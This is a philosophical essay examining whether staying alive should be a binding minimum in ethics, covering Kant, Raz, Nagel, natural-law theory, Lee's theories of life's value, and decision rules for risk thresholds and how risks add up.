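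Moen calls this the problem of subjectivity and examines four attempts to solve it. Rasmussen's own solution is to deny that the value of life depends on a choice. He thinks life is valuable because of what it is, and that we need to choose it only in order to do what we ought to do anyway. His evidence is that life is by nature an end in itself, which living things maintain by constant action. Moen replies that this is biology, not ethics. If Rasmussen means that our bodies automatically work to keep us alive, it doesn't follow that we ought to do what they prompt us to do. If he means that all our deliberate actions aim at life, nobody could fail to pursue it, and telling people to pursue it would be pointless.

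Nathaniel Branden accepted that ethics rests on a choice but argued that anyone who acts has already made it. As Rasmussen reconstructs his argument, you cannot value anything without valuing what makes valuing possible, and life makes it possible, so even a person who prefers to die implicitly accepts the value of life. Rejecting life would then be a performative contradiction, in which someone's actions conflict with their words, as when a person shouts that he never raises his voice.

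Moen answers that consistency requires only that a person value life to some extent, and the author in the burning house does value hers. The rescue is a sacrifice because her life matters to her. She is no more inconsistent than someone who sells a house she loves to pay for an operation.

Branden's defenders might say that whoever does not choose life is choosing death, since there is no third possibility. Moen answers that a hedonist could equally argue that Rand was choosing pain, since she did not make pleasure her ultimate value. She obviously wasn't, and a hedonist who ranks life below pleasure isn't choosing death either. He probably dreads death, because it would end his pleasures.

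Irfan Khawaja compares the choice to live with the principle of non-contradiction, which says that a thing cannot both be and not be in the same respect at the same time. Nobody can prove this principle, but anyone who argues against it has to rely on it, so the only way to give it up is to stop reasoning. Khawaja suggests that life binds agents in a similar way, since they can escape its requirements only by giving up the task of staying alive altogether. Moen thinks the comparison fails for the same reason as Branden's argument, since people can rank something above life without giving up on life. A woman who would die for her son still tries to stay alive in ordinary circumstances, but someone who makes even one exception to the principle of non-contradiction has abandoned it.

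The last attempt is Allan Gotthelf's. He thinks that asking what morally requires us to choose life is like asking how much a number weighs, because moral requirements arise only after that choice. But he also denies that the choice is optional. He says options are choices that a prior standard ranks as equally good, such as vanilla and chocolate ice cream, and no standard precedes the choice to live. A person also normally still exists whichever option they choose. He adds that anyone who deliberates about whether to go on living must already have an ultimate value to consult, and that, except in some extreme situations, the answer is "yes, of course".

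Moen replies that "optional" has a wider sense than this, in which we plainly can choose what to put first. He adds that ranking something above life does not usually kill people, since Kantians and utilitarians seem to stay alive. He finds no argument for "yes, of course".

Moen proposes that choosing to live is rational if the agent has reason to believe that her life will contain more happiness than unhappiness, and irrational if she has reason to believe the opposite. He thinks people recognise that happiness is better than suffering rather than choosing to find it so, and could not do otherwise without being a very different kind of creature. For this reason, he does not think his proposal merely moves the problem from life to happiness. Reasons apply even to Wright's terrorist, as long as he can tell happiness from suffering.

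Moen keeps a place for life in this scheme by using Rand's distinction between a purpose, which is what we ultimately want, and a standard, which is the measure we use to decide what to do. He takes happiness as the purpose and life as the standard. The two can differ because aiming directly at something is not always the best way to get it. An archer aims above the bull's eye in order to hit it, and someone who jogs for her health thinks about getting up the hill. Rand held that happiness comes from achieving one's values, so a person who chose her values by asking what already made her happy would be reasoning in a circle. Moen suggests that she might do better to aim at life and become happy as a result, but he says that whether this works is a question for psychology.

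This is probably the most useful point in the debate for a defender of the floor, because it explains why someone might follow a firm rule about survival without thinking survival matters most. People judge risks badly when they are excited or in despair, and a rule settled beforehand may serve them better than a fresh calculation each time. But the rule loses its justification wherever following it would clearly defeat its purpose, just as the archer, who aims high only because arrows fall, should aim at the target when she is at point-blank range. The purpose Moen gives the rule is also limited to the agent's own happiness, so the boy in the fire counts only because of what his mother would feel.

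### Survival as a condition of duty

Immanuel Kant argues against suicide without appealing to anyone's desires or happiness. In his lectures on ethics, excerpted in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Immanuel Kant*, he allows a man to have his foot amputated if it endangers his life, because the man's aim is to preserve himself. But suicide, he argues, destroys the person, not just something that belongs to him. Kant calls it contrary to our highest duty to ourselves, "for it annuls the condition of all other duties". The dead have no duties, so a duty to stay alive seems to come before all the others.

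Edwards, in *Kant On Suicide*, replies that this confuses the claim that I ought to do my duty as long as I am alive with the claim that I have a duty to go on living as long as possible. Kant's belief in the supreme importance of duty supports the first claim, but only the second would condemn suicide. Edwards imagines living in Melbourne next door to Samuel Blau, who has a heart attack while visiting him. Edwards would then have a duty to call a doctor, but he has no duty to live in Melbourne next door to Blau.

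The example is good but needs a qualification. Once Blau is on the floor clutching his chest, Edwards can't get rid of his duty by leaving for the airport. Similarly, someone who owes money due tomorrow does wrong by burning his savings tonight. A duty can therefore require people to remain able to carry it out, which sometimes means staying alive. But this is again transmission from ends to means, with a duty in place of the end. The resulting reason to survive is only as strong as the duty and lasts only until someone has carried it out.

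Kant wanted more than this. In a later work he sets aside the obligations that a suicide might break, such as those to a spouse, children or fellow citizens, and asks whether a man would still have to preserve his life "simply because he is a person". He answers that morality is an end in itself, and that someone who destroys the subject of morality in his own person removes morality from the world as far as he can.

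Edwards objects that a single death ends only one person's future moral acts, since other people can still act morally. A soldier's death in battle has the same effect, while a coward who runs away survives to act morally in the future, yet Kant admired the soldier and despised the coward. If Kant had been concerned with keeping moral agents alive, he should have preferred the coward.

Kant could answer that he condemns disposing of oneself as a mere means to some end of one's own, and that he never told anyone to preserve as many moral agents as possible. This is a better argument, but it rests on respect for persons rather than on the fact that the dead have no duties. That leaves open whether respect always requires a person to go on living. David Velleman, quoted in *Dignity Dementia and Death*, thinks that a person's death may be morally justified when they "cannot sustain both life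 and dignity".

Kant also says that using free will to destroy itself is self-contradictory. But using a power one last time to end it is not contradictory. The members of a chess club can vote to dissolve the club, and the vote is valid even though it is their last.

Even if Kant's argument succeeded, it would not produce a survival floor. Kant defines suicide by the intention to destroy oneself. He says that a man who shortens his life by heavy drinking is to blame for his own death, but is guilty of imprudence, not suicide. A survival floor limits the probability of death, whatever the agent intends. The climber who attempts the unclimbed face has no wish to die, so she breaches the floor without committing suicide in Kant's sense.

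### Recent defences of Kant

In his best-known argument against suicide, Kant tests whether the principle behind the act, its maxim, could become a universal law. He considers a man whose maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, when he expects living longer to bring more trouble than pleasure. Kant thinks a system of nature in which the same feeling both preserved life and destroyed it would contradict itself.

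Hardly anyone accepts this argument. Uleman (2016), in *No King and No Torture*, quotes the Kant scholar Henry Allison, who calls its failure "one of the few truly non-contentious claims in Kant scholarship". On the usual interpretation, a false promise fails the test because nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones. The maxim of suicide passes because a suicide doesn't depend on other people staying alive.

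Uleman tries to rescue the argument by asking what Kant meant by "nature". He can't have meant the physical world, because nothing in it could contradict its laws. He can't have meant our survival as animals either, since he thought a person should accept execution rather than give false testimony. Saying that suicide violates nature's purposes doesn't work either, because Kant thought we have to revise our account of those purposes when something in nature doesn't fit it.

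Uleman suggests that Kant meant a "practical nature", a human community living under moral law. Such a community relies on its members' respect for free rational willing and, when that respect fails, on ordinary hopes and fears, including the wish to stay alive, to keep them in line. Someone committed to suicide has rejected both, and Uleman argues that if everyone did so, law would have no basis.

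Threats do have little effect on people who don't mind dying, but it is less clear that suicide shows such a complete rejection of law. A woman with an incurable illness might decide to end her life and still keep her promises and pay her debts, and want her neighbours to keep and pay theirs. The author in the fire doesn't act on the maxim Kant describes, because she isn't trying to escape her troubles. Uleman's argument concerns one reason for dying, but a survival floor has to apply whatever the reason.

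Alvaro (2021), in *God and Kant's Suicide Maxim*, defends the prohibition on suicide without exceptions. He thinks the suicide maxim is incoherent in itself, because it directs a self-preserving nature to destroy itself. On his reading, Kant's test is not about what would happen if everybody acted on a maxim. He also argues that suicide defies God's authority and destroys the rational will, which pronounces the moral law.

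Anyone who appeals to a self-preserving nature has to answer Uleman's objections about animal survival and natural purposes. The appeal to God could support a strict prohibition, but the prohibition would then come from God's authority. It would hold just as well if the dead still had duties, so the dependence premise would add nothing.

### Needs that do not depend on goals

It might seem simpler just to say that people need to survive, since needs sound more binding than wants. McLeod distinguishes instrumental needs, which depend on an agent's goals, from absolute needs, which do not. A pianist needs to practise only if she wants to play well, but she needs food whatever she wants. Plants need nutrition too, and would have needed it even if no conscious creature had ever existed.

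Whether needs of this kind determine what anyone should do depends on what "normative" means, and McLeod finds three meanings in the literature. A statement of need might express a command or the speaker's approval. It might be true only relative to some standard of goodness, such as a conception of health. Or it might be able to justify an action. McLeod argues that statements about what an organism needs to survive are not normative in either of the first two senses, because they state biological facts. By contrast, what a human being needs to flourish depends partly on what we count as a good life.

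McLeod leaves it open whether survival needs can justify actions. The philosopher E. J. Lowe thought that needs themselves do so, but someone who believes that only beliefs and desires can justify actions will disagree. "Absolute" in McLeod's sense means independent of goals, which is not the same as overriding. He gives a factual account of what the floor would have to protect, but anyone who wants to make it binding still has to supply the reason.

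McLeod quotes Elizabeth Anscombe on the gap between a necessary condition and a binding reason. An organism may need a certain environment whether or not you want it to flourish, but whether this need has "the slightest influence on your actions" depends on what you want. A mushroom grower and a man with athlete's foot can agree about what a fungus needs, but the grower wants to provide it and the man wants to withhold it.

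People can take the same attitude to their own needs. McLeod's example is a hunger striker, who knows he needs food but refuses it. If he did not know this, his refusal would make no sense as a protest. Someone who thinks he ought to eat must give him a reason beyond the fact that he will die if he doesn't, because he already knows that.

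## Whether being alive is good in itself and should be maximised

Someone might tell the hunger striker that being alive is good in itself, whatever his protest achieves. If that is true, even a person with no projects or duties left has a reason to go on living. But a longer life would seem to contain more of this good than a shorter one, so people should apparently live as long as they can. That may be more than a defender of the floor wants to claim, because a floor sets only a minimum. The defender therefore has to decide whether the floor protects life itself or what life makes possible.

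### Life as a condition of good and bad

Raz holds that life is a precondition of good and normally a conditional good, but is not intrinsically and unconditionally good. He accepts a version of Epicurus' view that death is nothing to us, though he does not rely on the claim that only sensations are good or bad. On his view, a life gets its value from the activities, relationships and experiences that fill it. The value of living another year therefore depends on what that year would contain or, Raz adds, perhaps on what it is reasonable to expect it to contain. Only reasonable expectation can guide a decision, since nobody knows in advance what the year will contain.

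A conditional good is good only when other conditions hold. *Value Theory* (2014) gives the example of someone who thinks pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it. On a strict definition this goodness is not intrinsic, because it depends on the pleasure's relation to virtue, while on a looser definition it can be. The choice of definition is not substantive, since any claim made using one can be restated using the other. So the important word in Raz's thesis is "unconditionally". Life can be good for the person living it and can stop being good for them when its content changes, but it remains a precondition in both cases.

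The hardest cases for Raz are lives whose content is mostly bad. Edward (2022), in *Euthanasia and well-being*, examines a 2012 lecture in which Raz imagined two people living in unremitting great pain, one who chooses to die and one who chooses to go on. Raz could not see that either was making a mistake. Edward reads him as concluding that choosing to live is what makes such a life worth living. Edward thinks this conflicts with Raz's earlier book *The Morality of Freedom*, which holds that people pursue goals because they believe the goals have value independently of being chosen. If someone in great pain goes on living in order to experience more of the world, choosing that experience should not change whether it is worth having.

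Raz's *Value, Respect, and Attachment* suggests a solution. He holds that the reasons for different options are often incommensurate, so that neither side defeats the other. Reasons then make an option eligible without requiring anyone to take it. Experiencing the world and being free of pain could be related in this way. Both people would then be acting on good reasons that existed before they chose, and neither choice would have to create value.

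### The weight of experience

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that perception, desire, activity and thought are great benefits in themselves, even though they make misery possible as well as happiness. If everything that makes experience better or worse is set aside, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". A life can therefore be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good, because experience itself is a further good. The version first published in the journal *Noûs* describes the same benefits as formidable, but does not contain the passage about what remains when the good and bad elements are set aside.

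Nagel does not extend this value to mere biological survival. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now that ends in death twenty years later. But he does think the value grows with time, so Bach had more of it than Schubert simply because he lived longer. He argues that people experience their future as having no natural limit, so death at any age cancels goods that could have continued. He ends by suggesting that if there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have, a bad end may await us all.

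This comes close to what a survival maximiser needs, a good that every conscious person has and which increases with every extra day. But the suggestion that more life is always better could also rest on the content of experience. In *The Life-Value of Death*, Noonan (2013) takes up Nagel's phrase "whatever good there is in living" and finds that good in the enjoyed use of human capacities to experience the world, form relationships and act creatively. Enjoyed experience is not neutral, so Noonan's account gives no reason to prolong experience that nobody enjoys.

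### Life as a basic good

Natural-law theorists build ethics on a list of basic goods, which are parts of human well-being and worth pursuing for their own sake. *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics* gives a list that it describes as representative of the mainstream, in which life and health come first and include continued existence. Unlike Nagel, many of these theorists think the life of a person in a permanent coma is still good. The fact that most people would be indifferent between the coma and death does not persuade them otherwise, because they think people's preferences can fail to match what there is reason to prefer.

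The philosopher David Oderberg holds that life is both the precondition of pursuing every other good and a good in its own right. Lex Christianorum, a blog sympathetic to natural law, illustrates his view by comparing life to the hub of a wheel, with the other goods as spokes. If life were instead like a rucksack for carrying other goods, people could throw it away once it tore. The blog accepts Oderberg's conclusion but finds his argument for it confused.

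*Human Life as a Basic Good* (Echeñique, 2016) quotes Oderberg's argument at length. Oderberg says that people pursue knowledge for its own sake because it is part of human happiness. But whoever pursues knowledge is a living human being, and nobody can separate the pursuit from that person's life. He concludes that people must also pursue life for its own sake, as a part of happiness.

Echeñique replies that the same reasoning works for misery. People avoid ignorance for its own sake, and whoever avoids it is also a living human being. If being inseparable from the pursuit of good things made life a part of happiness, being inseparable from the avoidance of bad things would make it a part of misery. He raises the same problem for a simpler argument by Alfonso Gómez-Lobo:

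1. Happiness is intrinsically good.
2. Being alive is part of happiness.
3. The parts of anything intrinsically good are themselves intrinsically good.
4. So being alive is intrinsically good.

Replacing "happiness" with "misery" and "good" with "bad" leads to the conclusion that being alive is intrinsically bad. Both conclusions can't be true, and Echeñique argues that we must accept both sets of premises or reject both. He thinks the second premise is mistaken. Following Aristotle, he distinguishes the parts of happiness from its indispensable conditions. Aristotle wrote that without breathing or being awake, we could have nothing good or bad.

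The comparison shows that Gómez-Lobo's argument fails, but it does not quite show that life isn't a basic good. Someone could reject the third premise instead. Echeñique himself notes that knowledge may be intrinsically good even though belief, one of its parts, is not. A natural-law theorist who rejected that premise would lose the argument for the goodness of life but could still believe that life is good on other grounds.

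Two other arguments that being alive is good in itself look weak. Joseph Boyle pointed out that some families and health workers choose to keep people alive in what they know to be an irreversible coma, which suggests that they see life as worth preserving for its own sake. Echeñique answers that they may be obeying the law or hoping for a miracle, and that other people choose to let such patients die. Mark Murphy argued that since a fully healthy life is good, life at any lower level of health must also be good, though less so. But being alive, unlike health, does not come in degrees. If a gravely ill man has one organ that works well, that is good as far as it goes, but his condition as a whole may still not be good.

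Echeñique thinks life is an unusual kind of instrumental condition. Money helps a scholar to study because it buys her free time, and a state grant would do just as well. Nothing could replace the free time itself, at least for human beings as they are, yet free time is not part of knowledge. He thinks life is likewise irreplaceable for happiness but not part of it. People easily mistake it for a part of happiness because nothing can take its place.

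Even if the natural-law theorists are right, it does not follow that anyone should maximise life. Their rule for basic goods, as Echeñique quotes it from Gómez-Lobo, is never to intentionally destroy an instance of one. A person can follow that rule without trying to live as long as possible, just as a museum can refuse to burn any of its paintings without trying to own every painting. Like Kant's ban on suicide, the rule concerns intentions rather than risks, so it is not a survival floor either.

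### The endless empty life and the minute of hell

To test the claim that life itself is good, Andrew Y. Lee divides the total value of a life, for the person living it, into two parts. The value from content comes from the goods and bads within the life, such as pleasure, knowledge and pain. The value from life itself is whatever being alive adds beyond that. On what Lee calls the positive theory, this second part is greater than zero. Lee defends the neutral theory, on which it is exactly zero.

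The positive theory is attractive mainly because it allows for a life to be worth living even if its content is, on balance, bad. This requires life itself to add enough value to outweigh the bad content. Lee asks how this added value depends on the length of the life.

The simplest answer is that the value a life gets from life itself grows in proportion to its length. If τ is the length of a life in years and λ is this value, then λ = a × τ, where a is some positive number. Lee compares Paradise, an excellent life of normal length, with Eternity, an endless life of neutral grey experience with no pleasure, pain, desires, knowledge or friends. On this view, Eternity is better because it never ends and so has infinite value. It would still be better if Paradise lasted 999,999,999,999,999 years, because the value of Paradise would still be finite.

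The problem also arises with finite quantities. Suppose each year of being alive is worth 1, and the content of an excellent life is worth another 100 a year. An excellent life of 73 years is then worth 7,373. An empty life of 7,374 years is worth more, although nothing good happens in it.

A defender of the positive theory might reply that many plausible views run into trouble with very large numbers. The best-known example is the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim in population ethics that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Lee thinks the two cases differ because the lives in the Repugnant Conclusion are worth living by stipulation, while nobody has to accept that the grey years of Eternity are worth anything. Denying that they are removes the problem.

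Suppose instead that every life gets the same fixed amount b from life itself, however long it lasts, so that λ = b. Eternity then gets only b, and an excellent life is easily better. But b has to be large, because it must outweigh all the badness that builds up over a 73-year life whose content is mildly bad throughout, if that life is still to be worth living. Lee takes the 73 years from United Nations life expectancy figures for people born in 2020.

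Lee's Swift Hell is a life that lasts one minute and contains very nearly that much badness. Since 73 years contain about 38 million minutes, Swift Hell is roughly 38 million times as bad per minute as the long bad life. It still gets the full b for being a life, which just outweighs the suffering. The theory therefore implies that Swift Hell is worth living, but hardly anyone would choose it over no life at all.

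### A value that levels off

The most promising version of the positive theory lies between these two. The value from life itself could rise with length but level off below a maximum, so that an endless life would not get an infinite amount and a single minute would get hardly any. Lee writes this as

λ = (c × τ) / (τ + n)

where c is the maximum and n is the number of years a life needs to get half of it. When n is very large, the formula behaves like the proportional theory and Eternity becomes too good. When n is very small, it behaves like the fixed amount and short, terrible lives become worth living. Lee argues that no value in the middle avoids both problems, and works through the case where n is 73.

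The table sets c at 146 to keep the numbers simple. The bad life is only just worth living, the good life is its mirror image, and Short Hell is a one-year life that is also only just worth living according to the theory.

| Life | Length | From life itself | From content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternity | endless | 146 | 0 | 146 |
| Good life | 73 years | 73 | just under 73 | just under 146 |
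| Bad life | 73 years | 73 | just above −73 | just above 0 |
| Short Hell | 1 year | 1.97 | just above −1.97 | just above 0 |

Eternity comes out slightly better than the good life, which is hard to believe. Short Hell comes out as worth living, although its one year is nearly twice as bad as an average year of the bad life, which was supposed to be at the limit of what is worth living.

This is less damaging than the minute of hell. A year twice as bad as a mildly bad one need not be hellish, and someone who already thinks mildly bad lives are worth living might accept it. The defender can also lower n. If n is 20, the good life is worth about 57% more than Eternity, but a one-year life can be more than four times as bad as an average year of the bad life and still be worth living. So a defender can make one awkward result milder by making the other worse, and how bad the best compromise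 looks is partly a matter of judgment.

Lee raises a further objection that lowering n does not remove. Imagine a life that lasts 100,000 years, with content slightly better than that of the bad life but still negative. Its badness keeps building up, while the value it gets from life itself has almost stopped growing, so it is not worth living. If being alive can make 73 bad years worth living, it is odd that it cannot do the same for a longer run of slightly better ones.

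### Other ways to defend the positive theory

The value of life itself might depend on something other than length. If it depended on how varied a life is, a life containing pain, hunger, nausea and every other kind of mild suffering might be worth living even if nothing good happened in it. If it depended on how many goods the life contains, Eternity would get no value from life itself, and Short Hell would not be worth living. This second view avoids the bad results, but Lee asks why anyone would then attribute the extra value to life rather than to the goods. It is like saying that belief is valuable only when it amounts to knowledge. Raz can accept this comparison, because he does not claim that life adds anything to the value of its content.

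Another proposal is that life itself has some value, but that its content, meaning the good and bad things within it, has lexical priority, so that any good or bad, however small, counts for more. This has sensible implications for Eternity and Short Hell, but it also implies that a single pinprick would outweigh the whole value of being alive. Life itself would matter only when the goods and bads in a life exactly cancelled out. A defender could instead say that the two kinds of value cannot be compared at all, but would then have to give up the original idea that being alive can make up for bad content.

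Lives can also be compared by their average value per year rather than their total, but this makes one wonderful minute better than a long and excellent life. Lee considers a compromise that works like a total for short lives and like an average for long ones. This avoids that result, but implies that adding good years to a life can sometimes make it worse.

Nagel may have a better reply than any of these. He counts desire, activity and thought among the things that are great benefits in themselves, and Eternity contains no desires and presumably little activity or thought. He could say that the extra value comes from these benefits, so Eternity has almost none of it. On Lee's definitions, though, they would count as goods within a life. Lee allows for this, suggesting that people who think a bad life is worth living may be imagining one whose content is not bad on balance. For example, a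 woman who is often in pain but who thinks, notices things and wants to know what will happen next has more in her life than pain. Nagel and Lee could agree that her life is worth living and disagree only about how to describe the reason.

### What a neutral life leaves open

If life itself is neutral, survival still matters as a means to friendships, work and pleasure. But the author in the burning house had these reasons to stay alive and a stronger reason to go in, so such reasons do not establish a floor. For someone who can expect 40 more good years, a 1% risk of death means an expected loss of 0.4 good years, and a 10% risk means an expected loss of 4. The expected loss rises steadily with the risk, so a fixed limit on risk needs some other basis.

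Lee mentions a possible right to life based on the fact that life enables people to acquire goods. Raz (2001), in *Respecting people*, doubts that this fact can explain why people must respect each other's lives, and calls it "neither here nor there". The duty to respect a person's life does not vary with the value of what that life contains. Killing someone is no easier to justify because they are having a miserable year. Raz concludes that we must respect people, rather than their lives. If he is right, a floor that limits what we may do to others would have to rest on respect for them, whether or not being alive is good in itself.

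A defender of maximising can still accept the implication about Eternity and say that our intuitions about endless lives are unreliable. That reply seems reasonable for an infinite life, but it is harder to defend for the empty life of 7,374 years.

The defender could also give up the claim that life is good in itself and use Raz's view instead. Raz thinks it often makes no sense to maximise intrinsic goods. For example, someone choosing between an opera, a philosophy book and a dance party is not asking which will produce the most value. He thinks maximising makes more sense for instrumental goods and for conditions for achieving goods, such as educational opportunities and people's chances of staying alive longer. So the fact that life is a precondition may seem to favour maximising it.

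But a condition matters because of what it makes possible. A student who spent every term applying to more universities would gain opportunities to study but never use them, and the climber who never leaves camp is in a similar position.

The last argument for maximising does not require life to have value of its own. If Nagel is right that a person's future has no natural limit, the goods she would lose by dying could be enormous. Someone with 40,000 good years ahead of her would lose 400 of them, on average, by climbing a mountain with a 1% risk of death, and few climbs are worth that. She should be far more careful than people who expect to live to eighty. But she is still maximising good years, so she should reject precautions that would take away more than they save. If avoiding that 1% risk made every year a tenth worse, she would lose the equivalent of 4,000 good years to save 400.

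## What must continue, for how long and at what risk

Someone who treats survival as a minimum requirement, without trying to live as long as possible, still has to decide how much safety is enough. "Stay alive" doesn't specify whether a permanent coma counts, how far ahead she should look or how much danger she may accept. Depending on the answers, this requirement could rule out everything she could do or almost nothing.

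### What has to continue

A living body, a conscious subject and someone able to value things usually begin and end at about the same time, but an operation can leave the body alive and end the other two. Suppose a patient considers surgery with a 3% risk of death and a further 4% risk of permanent unconsciousness. Her body's 97% chance of survival meets a 95% floor, but her chance of waking up is only 93%, which is below it.

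The dependence premise determines which figure to use, because a permanently unconscious body values nothing. Permanent unconsciousness should therefore count as a failure to survive, just as death does. Anyone who wants the floor to protect the body needs a different argument, such as the natural-law view that life is good even in a coma.

The floor therefore gives nobody a reason either to keep a permanently unconscious patient alive or to let her die. Her earlier wishes or her family's beliefs may matter a great deal, but on other grounds. This applies only if her unconsciousness is permanent, because the floor requires that people keep the ability to value, or a prospect of regaining it. If it required them to go on valuing without a break, it would rule out general anaesthesia. If a man in a coma has a 20% chance of waking, that is his chance of surviving in the relevant sense.

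Huemer's example of a conscious robot without feelings, desires or moral beliefs suggests that valuing takes more than consciousness. But the ability to value need not be sophisticated. A man with advanced dementia who has forgotten his own name but still reaches for the biscuit tin is a valuer in Moen's sense.

This standard can fail to protect what a person wanted to survive for. Suppose a stroke leaves the mathematician cheerful and fond of her garden but unable to follow a proof. She has survived by this standard because she can still value things, but she has lost the project that gave her a reason to survive. A defender could raise the standard to include her mathematics. But the floor would then protect a particular way of living, and the dependence premise supports protecting only the ability to value something.

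### How far ahead to look

Everybody dies, so a survival floor needs a time limit. A floor that required a 95% chance of being alive in 150 years would rule out every action, because no action gives anyone that chance. If the floor covered only one day at a time, it would allow a lifetime of smoking, because one cigarette hardly changes anyone's chance of living until tomorrow.

The choice of period can decide a case by itself. Moen's dying man has two years to live, and an expensive medicine would give him two or three months more. If the floor requires him to survive for only one more year, he may refuse the medicine, but if it requires twenty-five months, he has to take it. It is hard to see what could make one of these periods correct.

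The period could instead follow the person's projects. For the father with the six-year-old daughter, the floor might cover the next twelve years. This fits the surviving part of the dependence premise, but the floor would cover someone with no plans beyond Friday only until Friday. A fixed period avoids this problem but cannot suit every age. A healthy thirty-year-old can easily have a 95% chance of living another ten years, but no ninety-five-year-old can.

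### Bans, priorities and limits

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how a supposedly overriding reason should work when nobody knows for certain whether an action goes against it. An absolute ban on risking one's life would leave the climber with nothing she was allowed to do, because almost every action, including staying in camp, has some chance of killing her. A rule that excluded only actions that are certain to kill would hardly ever apply. It would not exclude even jumping out of an aeroplane without a parachute, since a few people have survived such falls.

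Lexical priority avoids a total ban by comparing the options. The climber must take the safest one and may consider anything else only to break a tie. Suppose she has two ways home that differ in risk by one in a billion, and on the more dangerous one she would meet a brother she hasn't seen for thirty years. Lexical priority requires her to take the safer one. Since two options almost never have exactly equal risk, the other things she cares about would almost never affect her choice, and she would in practice be a survival maximiser.

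In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith gives the example of a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. If preventing a death has lexical priority over relieving headaches, nobody is permitted to make the drive, because it could end in a fatal accident.

Treating death as infinitely bad also makes different risks of death count as equally bad. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but one has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another a 1% chance and the last a minute chance. Infinite harm multiplied by any of these chances is still infinite, so the drugs come out equally bad and the doctor may pick any of them. Smith solves this by scoring deaths and headaches on separate scales and using the headache scale only when the options tie on deaths. The doctor must then choose the safest drug, as she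 should, but the drive to the pharmacy is still forbidden.

A risk threshold allows the drive, but any particular number is hard to justify. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney considers someone who wants to go to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Why should going be fine if the chance of breaking a promise is 27%, but strictly forbidden if it is 28%? Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but they have to be set somewhere so that drivers and police can agree on them. The climber doesn't need to agree on a limit with anyone, so this reasoning does little to justify a threshold for her.

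Tarsney tries to derive a limit from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Tarsney treats keeping a real promise as the best possible outcome and breaking one as the worst. On these assumptions, helping the friend dominates going to the game once the chance that a promise was made reaches 50%.

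The method does not limit how much the climber may risk her survival. Climbing the unclimbed face gives her a 60% chance of gaining 110 and staying at camp gives her no chance of it, so staying does not dominate climbing. That would still be true if the face were 99% likely to kill her. If she counts staying alive as infinitely good, the safest option always dominates, which gives survival lexical priority again.

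### When every option is too dangerous

A patient may face at least a 10% risk of death whatever he does, even if he refuses treatment. A floor that forbids all his options does not help him. If the floor no longer applies in such cases, he may choose a treatment with a 60% risk as freely as one with a 10% risk.

Smith's paper suggests a better rule. It combines lexical priority with the idea of a de minimis risk, one so small that people may ignore it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this strategy "discounting" and lists many philosophers who have used it to defend absolute moral rules. Applied to survival, it works like this:

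1. Treat any risk of death below the limit as if it were zero.
2. Choose the option with the lowest remaining risk.
3. If several options tie, choose between them on other grounds.

With a limit of 5%, camp and the ridge both count as safe, so the climber compares what they are worth and takes the ridge. The patient's options are all above the limit, so he takes the least dangerous. But lexical priority still applies above the limit. If one treatment has a 10% risk and another 10.001%, he must take the first even if it means losing both legs.

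A relative floor would give the patient some choice. It might require people to keep at least 95% of their best available chance of survival. The patient's best chance is 90%, so he could choose any treatment with a chance of 85.5% or more. The climber could still take the ridge but not the face. Everyone, including a ninety-five-year-old, would have a permitted option, because the safest one always passes. But a relative floor only limits how much of their best chance people may give up, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum chance of survival.

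### Roy's bound

Finding the safest option is harder when nobody knows the exact chances. A. D. Roy's 1952 "safety first" rule for investors needs only an average and a measure of spread. Suppose a family needs more than 20 sacks of grain to get through the winter. Its harvest averages 100 sacks, with a standard deviation of 16, so a harvest of 20 is five standard deviations below the average.

Chebyshev's inequality says that, whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability of landing at least k standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k². So the probability of disaster is at most 1/25:

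P(harvest ≤ 20) ≤ 16² / (100 − 20)² = 256 / 6,400 = 4%

Under Roy's rule, the family chooses the option with the lowest bound. If another crop averages 150 sacks with a standard deviation of 32, its bound is 32²/130², or about 6.1%. The family therefore stays with the first crop, although the second produces 50% more on average. A floor that capped the bound at 5% would also exclude the second crop, but a 7% cap would allow it.

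The 4% is a worst case. If harvests follow a bell curve, a shortfall of five standard deviations has a probability of less than one in a million, so a family that insisted on a bound of 1% would reject a very safe plan. But the bound is only as reliable as the estimates of the average and spread used to calculate it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, warns that rare extremes sometimes matter more than everything else and that nobody can reliably calculate their probability. A farmer whose records contain no great drought may badly underestimate the spread.

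Even a 4% risk is not reassuring if the family faces it every year. If 4% were the true figure, and one harvest did not affect the next, the family would have a 71% chance of running short at least once in thirty winters.

### How risks add up

If each of n independent acts has a probability p of killing a person, that person's chance of dying from them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5% limit on each act therefore allows two acts with a 3% risk each, although their combined risk is 5.91%. A person who takes a 0.1% risk 1,000 times has a 63.2% chance of dying, even though each risk is one-fiftieth of the limit.

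Someone could even get round the limit by dividing a single act into parts. Climbing the unclimbed face carries a 40% risk, which exceeds the limit. But if the climb consists of 1,000 equally dangerous moves, each move carries a risk of about 0.05%, which is within the limit, so the climber could finish the climb without breaching the floor.

Smith discusses two similar cases. In one, a pile of 10 million pills contains ten poisoned ones, and risks below one in 5 million can be ignored. Handing a friend a random pill has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her, which is above the limit. But the chance of handing her any particular poisoned pill is only one in 10 million, so someone who considered the poisoned pills one at a time could ignore them all. In the other case, a visitor without protective equipment has an 80% chance of infection during an hour in a quarantine ward. The chance of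 infection in any given second is tiny, so the visitor could ignore the risk in each second in turn.

Smith's solution is to also measure risk by how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal accident on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, so the driver may ignore that risk. If an unprotected visitor catches the disease, the infection needs no special explanation, whichever second it happens in, so splitting the hour into seconds makes no difference.

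This has an odd result if only one pill in the 10 million is poisoned. Drawing that pill at random would need no special explanation either, so nobody may ignore the risk, even if the drive to the pharmacy is more dangerous. A survival floor can handle the pills more simply by adding together the chances of all the ways one act could kill, since any poisoned pill would kill the friend. That does not help with the climber's thousand moves, because the rule still has to define where one act ends and the next begins.

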